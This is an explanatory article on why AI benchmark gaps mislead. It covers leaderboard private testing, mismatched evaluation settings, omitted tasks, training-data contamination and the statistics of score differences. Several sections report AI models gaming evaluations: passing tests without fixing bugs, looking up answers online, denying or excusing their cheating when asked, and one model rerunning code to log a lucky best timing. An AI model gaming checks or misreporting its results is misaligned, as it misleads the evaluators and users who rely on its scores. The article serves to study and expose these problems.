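The site's operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It called the spread in the simulation arbitrary. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the training result didn't show what would happen on the live site. Any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than xAI or OpenAI.

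The two sides barely disagree about how much luck can raise a score. For 50 equally good versions and 3,000 votes, Singh and colleagues calculate a benefit of 17.7 points, but their formula is an approximation that overestimates the benefit for numbers this small. The exact figure is about 14, not far from LMArena's 11. New votes do gradually remove this benefit. If a score combined 3,000 private votes with 3,000 new ones, the expected benefit would be half as large.

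The main disagreement is over versions that truly differ. Singh and colleagues count the whole benefit of choosing the best one as bias, and point out that it never fades. LMArena replied that a large and lasting gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. LMArena seems right that this part of the gain is real, at least in the sense that voters prefer that version. But voters can prefer a version for reasons other than ability. The programmer Willison (2025) noted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better. And if one company can choose among 27 versions while a rival enters its only one, the gap between their scores partly reflects how many versions each was able to test.

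LMArena's defense of its disclosure was also weaker. It said that its policy had been public since March 2024, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* did describe anonymous tests of unreleased models. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the old one hadn't made this clear. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response stressed that it published only the released model's score, since this practice lets a developer hide the other scores. He wanted a footnote on each top model listing how many versions were tested and all their scores.

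The rules have since changed, mostly to address the effect of luck on scores. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025) marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also explicitly allows testing several private versions of a model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) added that once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it or withhold the score.

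Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to ban the withdrawal of any score and to set a strict limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena's most recent rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include neither. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena still shares that model's results only with them. Readers who see a high score therefore still can't tell how many versions the developer tested to get it.

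### Llama 4 Maverick

Fresh votes don't measure the public model if they were collected on a different version. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised a very high Arena score, but the score came from an unreleased version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's match-ups and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

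The error was using the experimental version's score to support a claim about the released model. A similar error occurred with the December 2024 version of o3. This is different from picking a lucky score, because the experimental version may have fully earned its rank, and another 10,000 votes would only have measured its appeal more precisely.

Arena's current rules require a developer that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

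### Different settings in one table

A developer with only one version of its model can still run it in several ways and compare the best result with a rival's ordinary one. Google did this in December 2023, when it introduced Gemini Ultra as the first model to beat human experts on MMLU. The technical report, *Gemini*, gave scores for two methods. In the usual one, called 5-shot, the model sees five sample questions with answers and then answers once. In the other, the model writes out its reasoning 32 times. If enough attempts agree, their answer counts. Otherwise, the model answers directly.

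| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts | 90.0% | 87.3% | 2.7 points |
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 points |
| Google's product page | 90.0% (32 attempts) | 86.4% (5-shot) | 3.6 points |

On its product page, Google compared the best Gemini figure with the lower GPT-4 figure, and noted in a footnote that earlier models were evaluated with different prompting techniques. The Decoder pointed out at the time that Gemini won with only one of the two methods. The claim about human experts also depended on the method, because their estimated score was 89.8%.

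Using different methods for the two models added only about 0.9 points to Gemini's lead. The choice of method mattered far more, since the 32 attempts raised Gemini's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by 0.9. Even if the product page had used the 32 attempts for both models, it would not have shown that GPT-4 led under the usual method. Google did print all four scores in the report, and it either ran GPT-4 both ways or quoted OpenAI's figure.

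xAI's chart for Grok 3 in February 2025 had a larger mismatch. It showed scores on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, using a method called cons@64. The model tries each problem 64 times, and its most frequent answer counts. This can help a great deal. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of attempts and scatters its mistakes over many different answers, the right answer will almost always be the most common one.

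According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025), Grok 3 scored 93.3 this way and Grok 3 mini scored 90.8, compared with 86.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. On a single attempt, Grok 3 scored 77.3 and Grok 3 mini scored 82. This put Grok 3 9.3 points behind o3-mini instead of 6.7 points ahead.

*Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks* (2025) reports that an OpenAI employee accused xAI of misleading people and that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin defended the chart. He said OpenAI had published similar charts. According to Tech Edition (2025), those mostly compared OpenAI's own models with one another. That is a weak defence of OpenAI, because a chart with mismatched settings can exaggerate progress between generations just as easily as a lead over a competitor. The single-attempt scores also don't show which model was better with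 64 attempts. Readers needed o3-mini's consensus score for that comparison, and an independent researcher later made a chart showing nearly every model under that method.

### Missing tasks

Developers sometimes leave out part of a benchmark. OpenAI skipped 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI also used 477 problems for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models.

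The omitted problems could change which model leads, as could the nine tasks missing from Fable 5.2's score on Agents' Last Exam. A model that scores 75% on 477 problems would score between 71.6% and 76.2% on all 500, so a rival that scored 74% on the full set could be ahead or behind.

The true effect is probably much smaller. Leaving tasks out can also be right. Epoch AI itself excludes 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines, for example because a test needs network access. If even a correct solution would fail on such a problem, including it would only lower every model's score. Leaving tasks out is fair if the evaluator chooses them without regard to how the models did on them and drops the same ones for every model. Readers who compared OpenAI's scores with results from all 500 problems couldn't see that either condition was met, though nothing suggests that OpenAI chose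 the 23 omitted problems to help its models.

Evaluators can also be selective about which results they check for errors. After finding three more cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had reached answers by unintended routes, Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, from 83.97% to 83.73%. Among the single-agent setups, it rechecked only the one with the best score, a choice that worked against its own headline number. A team that investigates only its disappointing scores biases its results upward, because it corrects the errors that lowered its scores but not those that raised them.

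### Choosing the benchmarks

Selecting which benchmarks to report has a similar effect to selecting versions. Suppose two equally capable models take 20 benchmarks, and the difference between their scores on each has a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer publishes only the five results that most favor its model, that model will usually lead on all five, by an average of about 3.6 points.

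Selective reporting is hard to detect when there are also good reasons to drop a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions and some task descriptions are too vague. OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve. Those problems are a sensible place to look for tests that reject correct solutions, but a poor place to look for tests that accept incorrect ones. The faults may well justify retiring the benchmark, but each developer decides when a test's faults have become too serious, and it knows its own score when it decides.

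Evidence on how often launch tables leave out bad results is mostly anecdotal, and some of it shows companies including them. xAI's page for Grok 4.6 in August 2026 compared four models on ten benchmarks, and Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026) found that competitors had the best score on seven. xAI used the best self-reported or publicly available results for those competitors, so any selection would have favored them. Google's report on Gemini also showed Gemini Ultra clearly losing to GPT-4, 87.8% to 95.3%, on the sentence-completion benchmark HellaSwag. Google had found that a little extra training on related web pages could raise Gemini's score to 96.0%, but chose not to use that figure.

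### Negative results

Unpublished results are harder to judge because readers usually don't know they exist. Suppose a new model is truly 1 point better than the old one, and the measured lead varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 3 points. If developers publish only the tests in which the new model leads, the average published lead will be about 2.8 points. Preregistration helps because readers then know which tests to expect results from.

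The versions withdrawn from Chatbot Arena are a documented case of unreported results. Meta's 27 private versions each received votes, but outsiders know about them only because Singh and colleagues investigated, and they still don't know the scores. Google handled an omission better in the Gemini report. It didn't give a score for LAMBADA, a language benchmark, but it said that it had left the result out because of concerns about leaked data.

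In April 2026, Anthropic published a result showing that Claude Opus 4.7 scored much lower than its predecessor on MRCR v2, a test in which a model must find a particular passage among several very similar ones hidden in a long text. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* lists the scores beside some of the new model's gains.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 80.8% | 87.6% |
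| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 83.7% | 79.3% |
| MRCR v2, 256,000 tokens | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | 78.3% | 32.2% |

A table with only the first two rows would have shown a solid improvement. Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Opus 4.7*, quoted a customer who praised the new model's consistency on long texts, so a reader of both documents would have had mixed impressions.

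People disagreed about what the drop meant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* that, as he understood it, Opus 4.6 had used a very large thinking budget that Opus 4.7 doesn't support. If so, part of the 33-point drop at 256,000 tokens reflects a difference in settings, but customers still lose the performance because they can't use the old setting on the new model. An Anthropic engineer criticised the test, saying it relies on distracting passages that don't resemble real use. The engineer said the company had kept MRCR in the report for scientific honesty but was phasing it out in favour of GraphWalks, another long-text benchmark.

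Both explanations are plausible, and readers could weigh them because they had the numbers. Anthropic had already left MRCR out of its report on Claude Mythos Preview for the reasons the engineer gave, so readers of that report can't tell whether Mythos had the same weakness.

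## Had one model seen the test, trained for it or cheated on it?

A developer can match every setting, publish every result and still report a misleading gap if one of the models had already seen the test in training. The newer model is more likely to have seen it, because benchmarks stay in use for years and people post the questions and answers on the web, where developers gather training data. A model whose training data end before a benchmark appears can't have learned from it, but its successor may have been trained on it many times.

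Suppose two models can each solve 60% of a test unaided, but a fifth of the problems, of average difficulty, leaked into the newer model's training data. If the newer model gets all the leaked problems right, it scores 68% and seems to lead by 8 points.

Leaked questions are only one of the ways a model can get such an advantage:

- The training data contain the test questions themselves, perhaps with answers.
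- The training data contain reworded or translated versions, which a search for exact matches will miss. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, cite an experiment from 2023 in which fine-tuning brought a small Llama model level with GPT-4 on benchmarks such as MMLU.
- The model has practised the same kind of task without seeing any question from the test.
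- The model finds the answer during the test, for instance on the web, or finds a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task.

A model can't have seen or trained on a test written after its training ended, but it can still cheat. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, points out that an agent can look up a solution even to a benchmark newer than the agent itself. Practice on similar tests can also still give a model a very large advantage.

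### Practice on the same kind of task

Developers have good reasons to train models on the kinds of tasks people will give them, and nobody regards this as cheating. But Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that such training can account for most of the apparent superiority of one generation or family of models over another.

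They tested 56 open base models (models that have not yet had the extra training that turns them into assistants) on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They split the models at November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe practices such as mixing instructions and sample answers into the main training data. Newer models might also score higher because they had used more computing power, so the team estimated their lead at equal computing power:

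> accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

Here C is the computing power used in training, c marks the point where scores begin to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead.

The team then trained every model on the same practice material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. As a check, they also tried to create a generation gap artificially by training some of the older models on practice material and comparing them with the older models as released.

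| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

None of the differences after equal practice was statistically significant. Scores still rose steadily with computing power, so the models had not all hit a ceiling.

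Leaked questions are a poor explanation for the original gap, because the newer models' lead depended on the format of the test. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored that way, the newer models had no significant lead. When the team presented the same questions as a choice between A, B, C and D, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU, their lead disappeared when the team dropped the multiple-choice format. The newer models' advantage was mostly in answering multiple-choice questions, and they didn't necessarily know more.

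Gaps between model families shrank in the same way. As released, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of computing power, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After equal training for the test, all three families followed about the same trend. Individual models moved by 7.7 places on average in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. These shifts are hard to reconcile with the view that rankings stay the same even when scores change, and they help explain Hardt's caution about ranking language models.

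The results also bear on "emergence", the claim that some abilities are absent in small models and appear suddenly in large ones. On MMLU, the older models did no better than guessing until their training had used roughly 10²² arithmetic operations. The sharp rise remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a score that gives partial credit, although others had blamed emergence on all-or-nothing scoring. After the models trained on 64,000 practice examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, some twenty times lower, and a simple trend with no threshold explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. So a small model at chance and a large one well above it may differ much less in knowledge than in their scores, because the small one hasn't learned how to take the test.

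Whether the original 19-point gap was misleading depends on what people use it to claim. Someone who wants a model to solve school mathematics problems has no reason to care that it got good at them through practice. But the gap is misleading as evidence that developers had found a way to get more general ability out of the same computing power. By the team's measure, progress of that kind since November 2023 was between a sixth and a fifth of its apparent size. The comparison also holds computing power equal, so a newer model trained with ten times as much could still be better than its predecessor.

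Equal practice is difficult to arrange for commercial models. An evaluator needs plenty of suitable practice material, the money to train every model on it, and access to the models' weights or a fine-tuning service. For long agentic tasks, the practice material may exist only inside the companies. Nobody has shown that equal practice would close the gaps between the leading models of 2026, which differ from one another in many more ways than those 56 models did.

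### Fresh and rewritten tests

An evaluator who can't retrain the models can change the test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and several families did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop further, which suggests partial memorisation. But the leading models at the time showed little or no drop, and even overfitted models could solve many problems they had never seen. In this case, leaks probably made the gap between the leading and weaker models look smaller than it was.

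GSM1k was expensive to write and stays useful only while it is secret. Liang and colleagues automated the process in a system called ArxivRoll, which builds a new test every six months from recent scientific papers. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, choose the sentences that fill a gap, or pick the passage that comes next. The team publishes each test after using it once and then retires it. To measure inflation, they compare a model's public score with its score on the private test:

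> inflation = 2 × (public − private) / (public + private)

A model that scores 80% in public and 40% in private gets an inflation figure of 0.67, and one that scores 50% on both gets 0. One Llama model's score varied little across 32 versions of the test generated from the same papers (the standard deviation was under 1 point), so the method is at least repeatable. But putting sentences in order is a different skill from, say, solving mathematics problems, so a model can have a high inflation figure just because the private test is harder or because it is bad at that sort of puzzle. The figure is more useful for comparing two models on the same pair of tests than for measuring how inflated either model's score is.

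Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) built that comparison into a statistical test called ConStat:

1. Choose a reference benchmark for the one under suspicion. It can be a reworded version, a set of new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark of the same skill.
2. Run a group of other models on both, and fit a curve that predicts the score on the suspect benchmark from the score on the reference.
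3. See how far the model in question lies above the curve, and resample the results many times to check whether chance could explain it.

If models that score 60% on the reference benchmark usually score 70% on the suspect one, a model that scores 60% and 78% is 8 points higher than expected. A harder reference doesn't bias the comparison, because it lowers the other models' scores too. The choice of reference also helps to identify the cause. An excess over a reworded version of the suspect benchmark suggests that the model remembers the wording, while an excess that appears only against a different benchmark suggests preparation for the suspect benchmark in particular. ConStat flagged several popular open models, including members of the Llama, Mistral and Yi families.

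ConStat can't detect exposure that all the models share, though exposure of that kind does less to distort a capability gap.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 most developers used SWE-bench Verified to compare coding models, although its problems and their real fixes were both in public repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cited contamination and the faulty tests mentioned earlier as the reasons for dropping it in February.

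Of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, about 82 (59.4%) had serious faults, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description left out. These faults make contamination worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the details that the hidden tests require.

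OpenAI had noticed this in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned release notes that describe the parameter the test required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, to draw out details that could only have come from training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human-written fix exactly or almost exactly for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix during the questioning, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of it.

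OpenAI concluded that rising scores on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training. This goes further than its published evidence, because OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model remembered or how much that raised its score. Models from all three companies had seen some of the material, so it is unclear which company gained most. Still, the benchmark could not reliably rank the leading models, because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and perhaps one problem in six was faulty.

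Scores kept rising anyway. If all 82 faulty problems were unsolvable without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which means it failed about 30 of the 500 problems and must have passed at least 50 or so of the faulty ones. Memorization could explain this, but some of the faulty problems may be solvable without it. A strong programmer can sometimes guess what name a project would give a function, and OpenAI had picked problems that o3 did not reliably solve, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally.

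### Anthropic's check on Mythos Preview

In Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic tried to find out how much of the model's lead came from memorised solutions. A Claude model compared every submitted solution with the official one and estimated the probability that the submission had been memorised, ignoring similarities that any competent solution would share. A simpler program looked for copied comments. If either flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic dropped the problem for all the models and recalculated the scores.

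The main setting removed 8% to 15% of the problems on each benchmark, which shrank Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The last column shows each lead minus 3.5 points.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Lead after filtering, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
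| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Anthropic repeated this at every level of strictness, and Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead except where so few problems were left that the scores became erratic. On the problems least likely to have been memorised, Mythos Preview scored about the same as on the full set, while Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher. Anthropic accepts that this could be because Mythos Preview had memorised some hard problems that the older models couldn't solve. It could also be because the flagged problems are harder and Mythos Preview was good enough to solve them anyway.

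The check is fairly strong evidence that memorization didn't create most of the lead, but weaker evidence of the lead's exact size. The filter looks for solutions that resemble the official one, so it could easily miss a model that has memorized only a hidden requirement and writes its own code, as GPT-5.2 apparently did. It may also have removed problems that Mythos Preview solved without memorization, because correct solutions are more likely than wrong ones to resemble the official one.

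Anthropic used different methods for other benchmarks. Most of the questions and answers in CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts, were in the training data, so Anthropic rewrote 100 items to change the right answer while keeping the difficulty about the same. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, so having the answers in the training data had apparently helped them little. The published comparison didn't include Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview led by about 25 points on the full test. Anthropic left out the result for another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because many of its images were in the training data and the questions couldn't easily be rewritten.

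On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 3.2 points. When it had no web access and answered without thinking first, it got 24.0% of the questions right. It worked out some of those answers through long deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% it got right in short responses a better upper limit on memorisation. That limit is nearly five times the lead. Without the same figure for Opus 4.6, nobody can tell whether memorisation helped the new model more than the old one.

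The cleanest evidence comes from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.6 could have seen the problems. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Two of the three AI judges were Claude models, but the third, Gemini, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

### Successes that don't count

A model can also pass a brand-new test by cheating. In 2025, CAISI searched its old test transcripts for cheating, using an AI model to find cases and people to confirm them. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have fixed the bug, which added about 1 percentage point to its score. o3 had looked up the real fix in 2 tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges,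 the only models CAISI found solving tasks with answers from the web were GPT-5, which did it three times, and its predecessor o3, which did it once. Finding a solution on the web takes some skill, so this kind of cheating may favour newer, more capable models.

Newer models don't always cheat more, however. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model tried to cheat at least sometimes in the institute's own hacking tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. Asking the models afterwards could not replace reading the transcripts, because they often failed to admit what they had done or described it as allowed.

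Some models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that a model rewarded in training for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work.

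These rates can't simply be subtracted from a benchmark score. Cheating raises a score only if a shortcut exists, the model takes it, and it would otherwise have failed:

> score = p + (1 − p) × s × c

Here p is the share of tasks the model can solve honestly, s is the share of the remaining tasks that have a working shortcut, and c is how often the model takes one. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of the tasks honestly, and a tenth of the rest have a working shortcut. If one model takes the shortcut 0.8% of the time and the other 62.8%, the second will appear to lead by about 2.5 percentage points. If half of the remaining tasks have a shortcut, the false lead is about 12 points.

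The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a similar test called CheatBench in the autumn of 2026. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of any model, and 39% for the next lowest. Gray Swan measured a rate of 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and lower rates for four OpenAI models. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often each model cheated on the benchmark in question, since rates from other tests show only that cheating is a risk.

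Even an evaluator who catches the cheating has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) ran into this when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the result depended almost entirely on what it did with those attempts. R&D World gives the three estimates, each for a 50% success rate:

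| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures can understate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Leaving them out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Someone comparing Sol with an older model that rarely cheats could use the same runs to report a gap more than twenty times as large under one rule as under another.

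## Is the difference larger than chance, and what does its size mean?

METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol came with an interval, though a very wide one. Most announced gaps come with none, even though every benchmark score depends partly on chance. A gap that is clearly not due to chance can still look large or small depending on how the test is scored.

### The standard error of a gap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from all the similar tasks it could have contained. The standard error is roughly how far a measured score typically lies from the score the model would get on an endless supply of such tasks. For n pass-or-fail tasks with one attempt each, and a score of p:

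> standard error of a score = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 83% on 500 tasks. The standard errors are 1.8 and 1.7 points. If the models had taken separate sets of tasks, the two errors would combine:

> standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The standard error of the gap is 2.5 points, so the 3-point gap is 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 22% of the time. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance 5% of the time.

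But models usually take the same tasks, and they tend to struggle with the same ones. If the sample happens to be easy, both scores rise and the gap hardly changes. A paired analysis takes this into account, using the correlation r between the two models' results task by task:

> standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the same gap becomes 2.2 standard errors. Counting the tasks on which the models disagree is the easiest way to see why.

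| Correlation | Tasks only B solves | Tasks only A solves | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 68 | 2.5 points | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 30 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 15 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

B solves 15 more tasks than A in every row, but a 30-to-15 split is much less likely to occur by chance than an 83-to-68 split.

A correlation of 0.7 is probably too high for two unrelated models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually about equal to the standard error of one model's score. This implies a correlation of about 0.5, at which the 3-point gap is not significant. Two versions of the same model may well agree more often than unrelated models do.

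Outsiders can use Wang's rule to make a rough check without seeing the results for each task. For the 122 tasks of Agents' Last Exam, the rule gives a standard error of 3.6 to 4.5 points for any score between 20% and 80%. If each model made one pass-or-fail attempt per task, GPT-6.2 Astra's 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 was only 1.2 to 1.5 standard errors.

The size of a statistically significant gap can also be very uncertain. In the last row of the table, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points.

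### How many tasks a test needs

A test's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. For 80% power, the number of tasks is:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the task-by-task difference / gap²

Detecting B's 3-point lead requires about 790 shared tasks if the correlation is 0.7 and about 1,300 if it is 0.5. If the models are given different tasks, each needs about 2,600. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a lead half as large requires four times as many tasks.

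Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. (That figure is a slip, since the example's assumed correlation of 0.5 should give about 730.) Many benchmarks are far smaller, and agent benchmarks sometimes have fewer than 100 tasks. The usual statistics apply once models solve some of the tasks and fail others, even if the tasks are too hard to solve by guessing. Designers may think that this difficulty makes a few tasks enough, and Wang accepts this for something like a famous open problem, where one solution settles the matter.

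Low power can also exaggerate gaps. With 500 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, a true 3-point lead has only about a 40% chance of being significant. If evaluators published only the significant results, the average published lead would be about 4.7 points, because only the larger measured leads would reach significance. An evaluator who finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the models are equally good, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

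### Related tasks and repeated attempts

These formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but many benchmarks contain several questions about one passage or the same problem in several languages. A model that misreads the passage may get every question about it wrong. Treating each group of related tasks, or cluster, as the sampled unit corrects for this.

Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors from Anthropic models' results. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so DROP was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10, so clustering sometimes makes very little difference.

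A second source of chance is the model itself, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, points out that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several attempts per task reduces this noise. Under Miller's assumptions about difficulty, using ten attempts per question instead of one on a 198-question test like GPQA-Diamond would lower the smallest gap his method reliably detects from about 13 points to about 7.

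Averaging works best together with pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator uses neither method. Using either one alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Running a benchmark more times does not remove the chance variation that comes from which tasks it contains. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals only on variation between runs. Such an interval is right for a claim about the benchmark's own tasks, but too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general.

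Setting a model's randomness to zero isn't a good way to reduce noise in its scores. The model may then always get a question right that it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it would otherwise get right 40% of the time. The scores stop varying between runs, but they depend more heavily on which questions are in the test.

Evaluators also have to average the attempts rather than pick the best one. Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview picking the best after it had finished speeding up a piece of code. The model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code, and recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had written in its notes that the stable median was about 7.58 and that the reruns were a search for a lucky measurement.

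Published standard errors may often be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40% to 60%. The true errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, and a gap reported as 2.2 standard errors would be about 0.9 to 1.3.

### Many benchmarks at once

If two equally good models are compared on 20 benchmarks and the results are independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the developer publishes every result. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 20 benchmarks a gap has to exceed about 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96.

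Comparing many models has the same effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's formulas to any number of models and applies them to six open models that answered 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. Six models make 15 pairwise comparisons, and the paper concludes that claims about their ranking need both a paired analysis and a correction for the number of comparisons.

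Testing each benchmark separately, with a correction for multiple comparisons, can also hide a real gap. If B leads by one standard error on each of 20 independent benchmarks, none of the leads is significant, but the average lead is about 4.5 of its own standard errors above zero. An evaluator who wants to know whether B is better overall should test the average.

### Which gains survived on small mathematics tests

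Much of the 2025 research on reasoning models relied on very small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points. By Wang's rule, two models that score around 30% on a single attempt must differ by about 16 points for the gap to be statistically significant.

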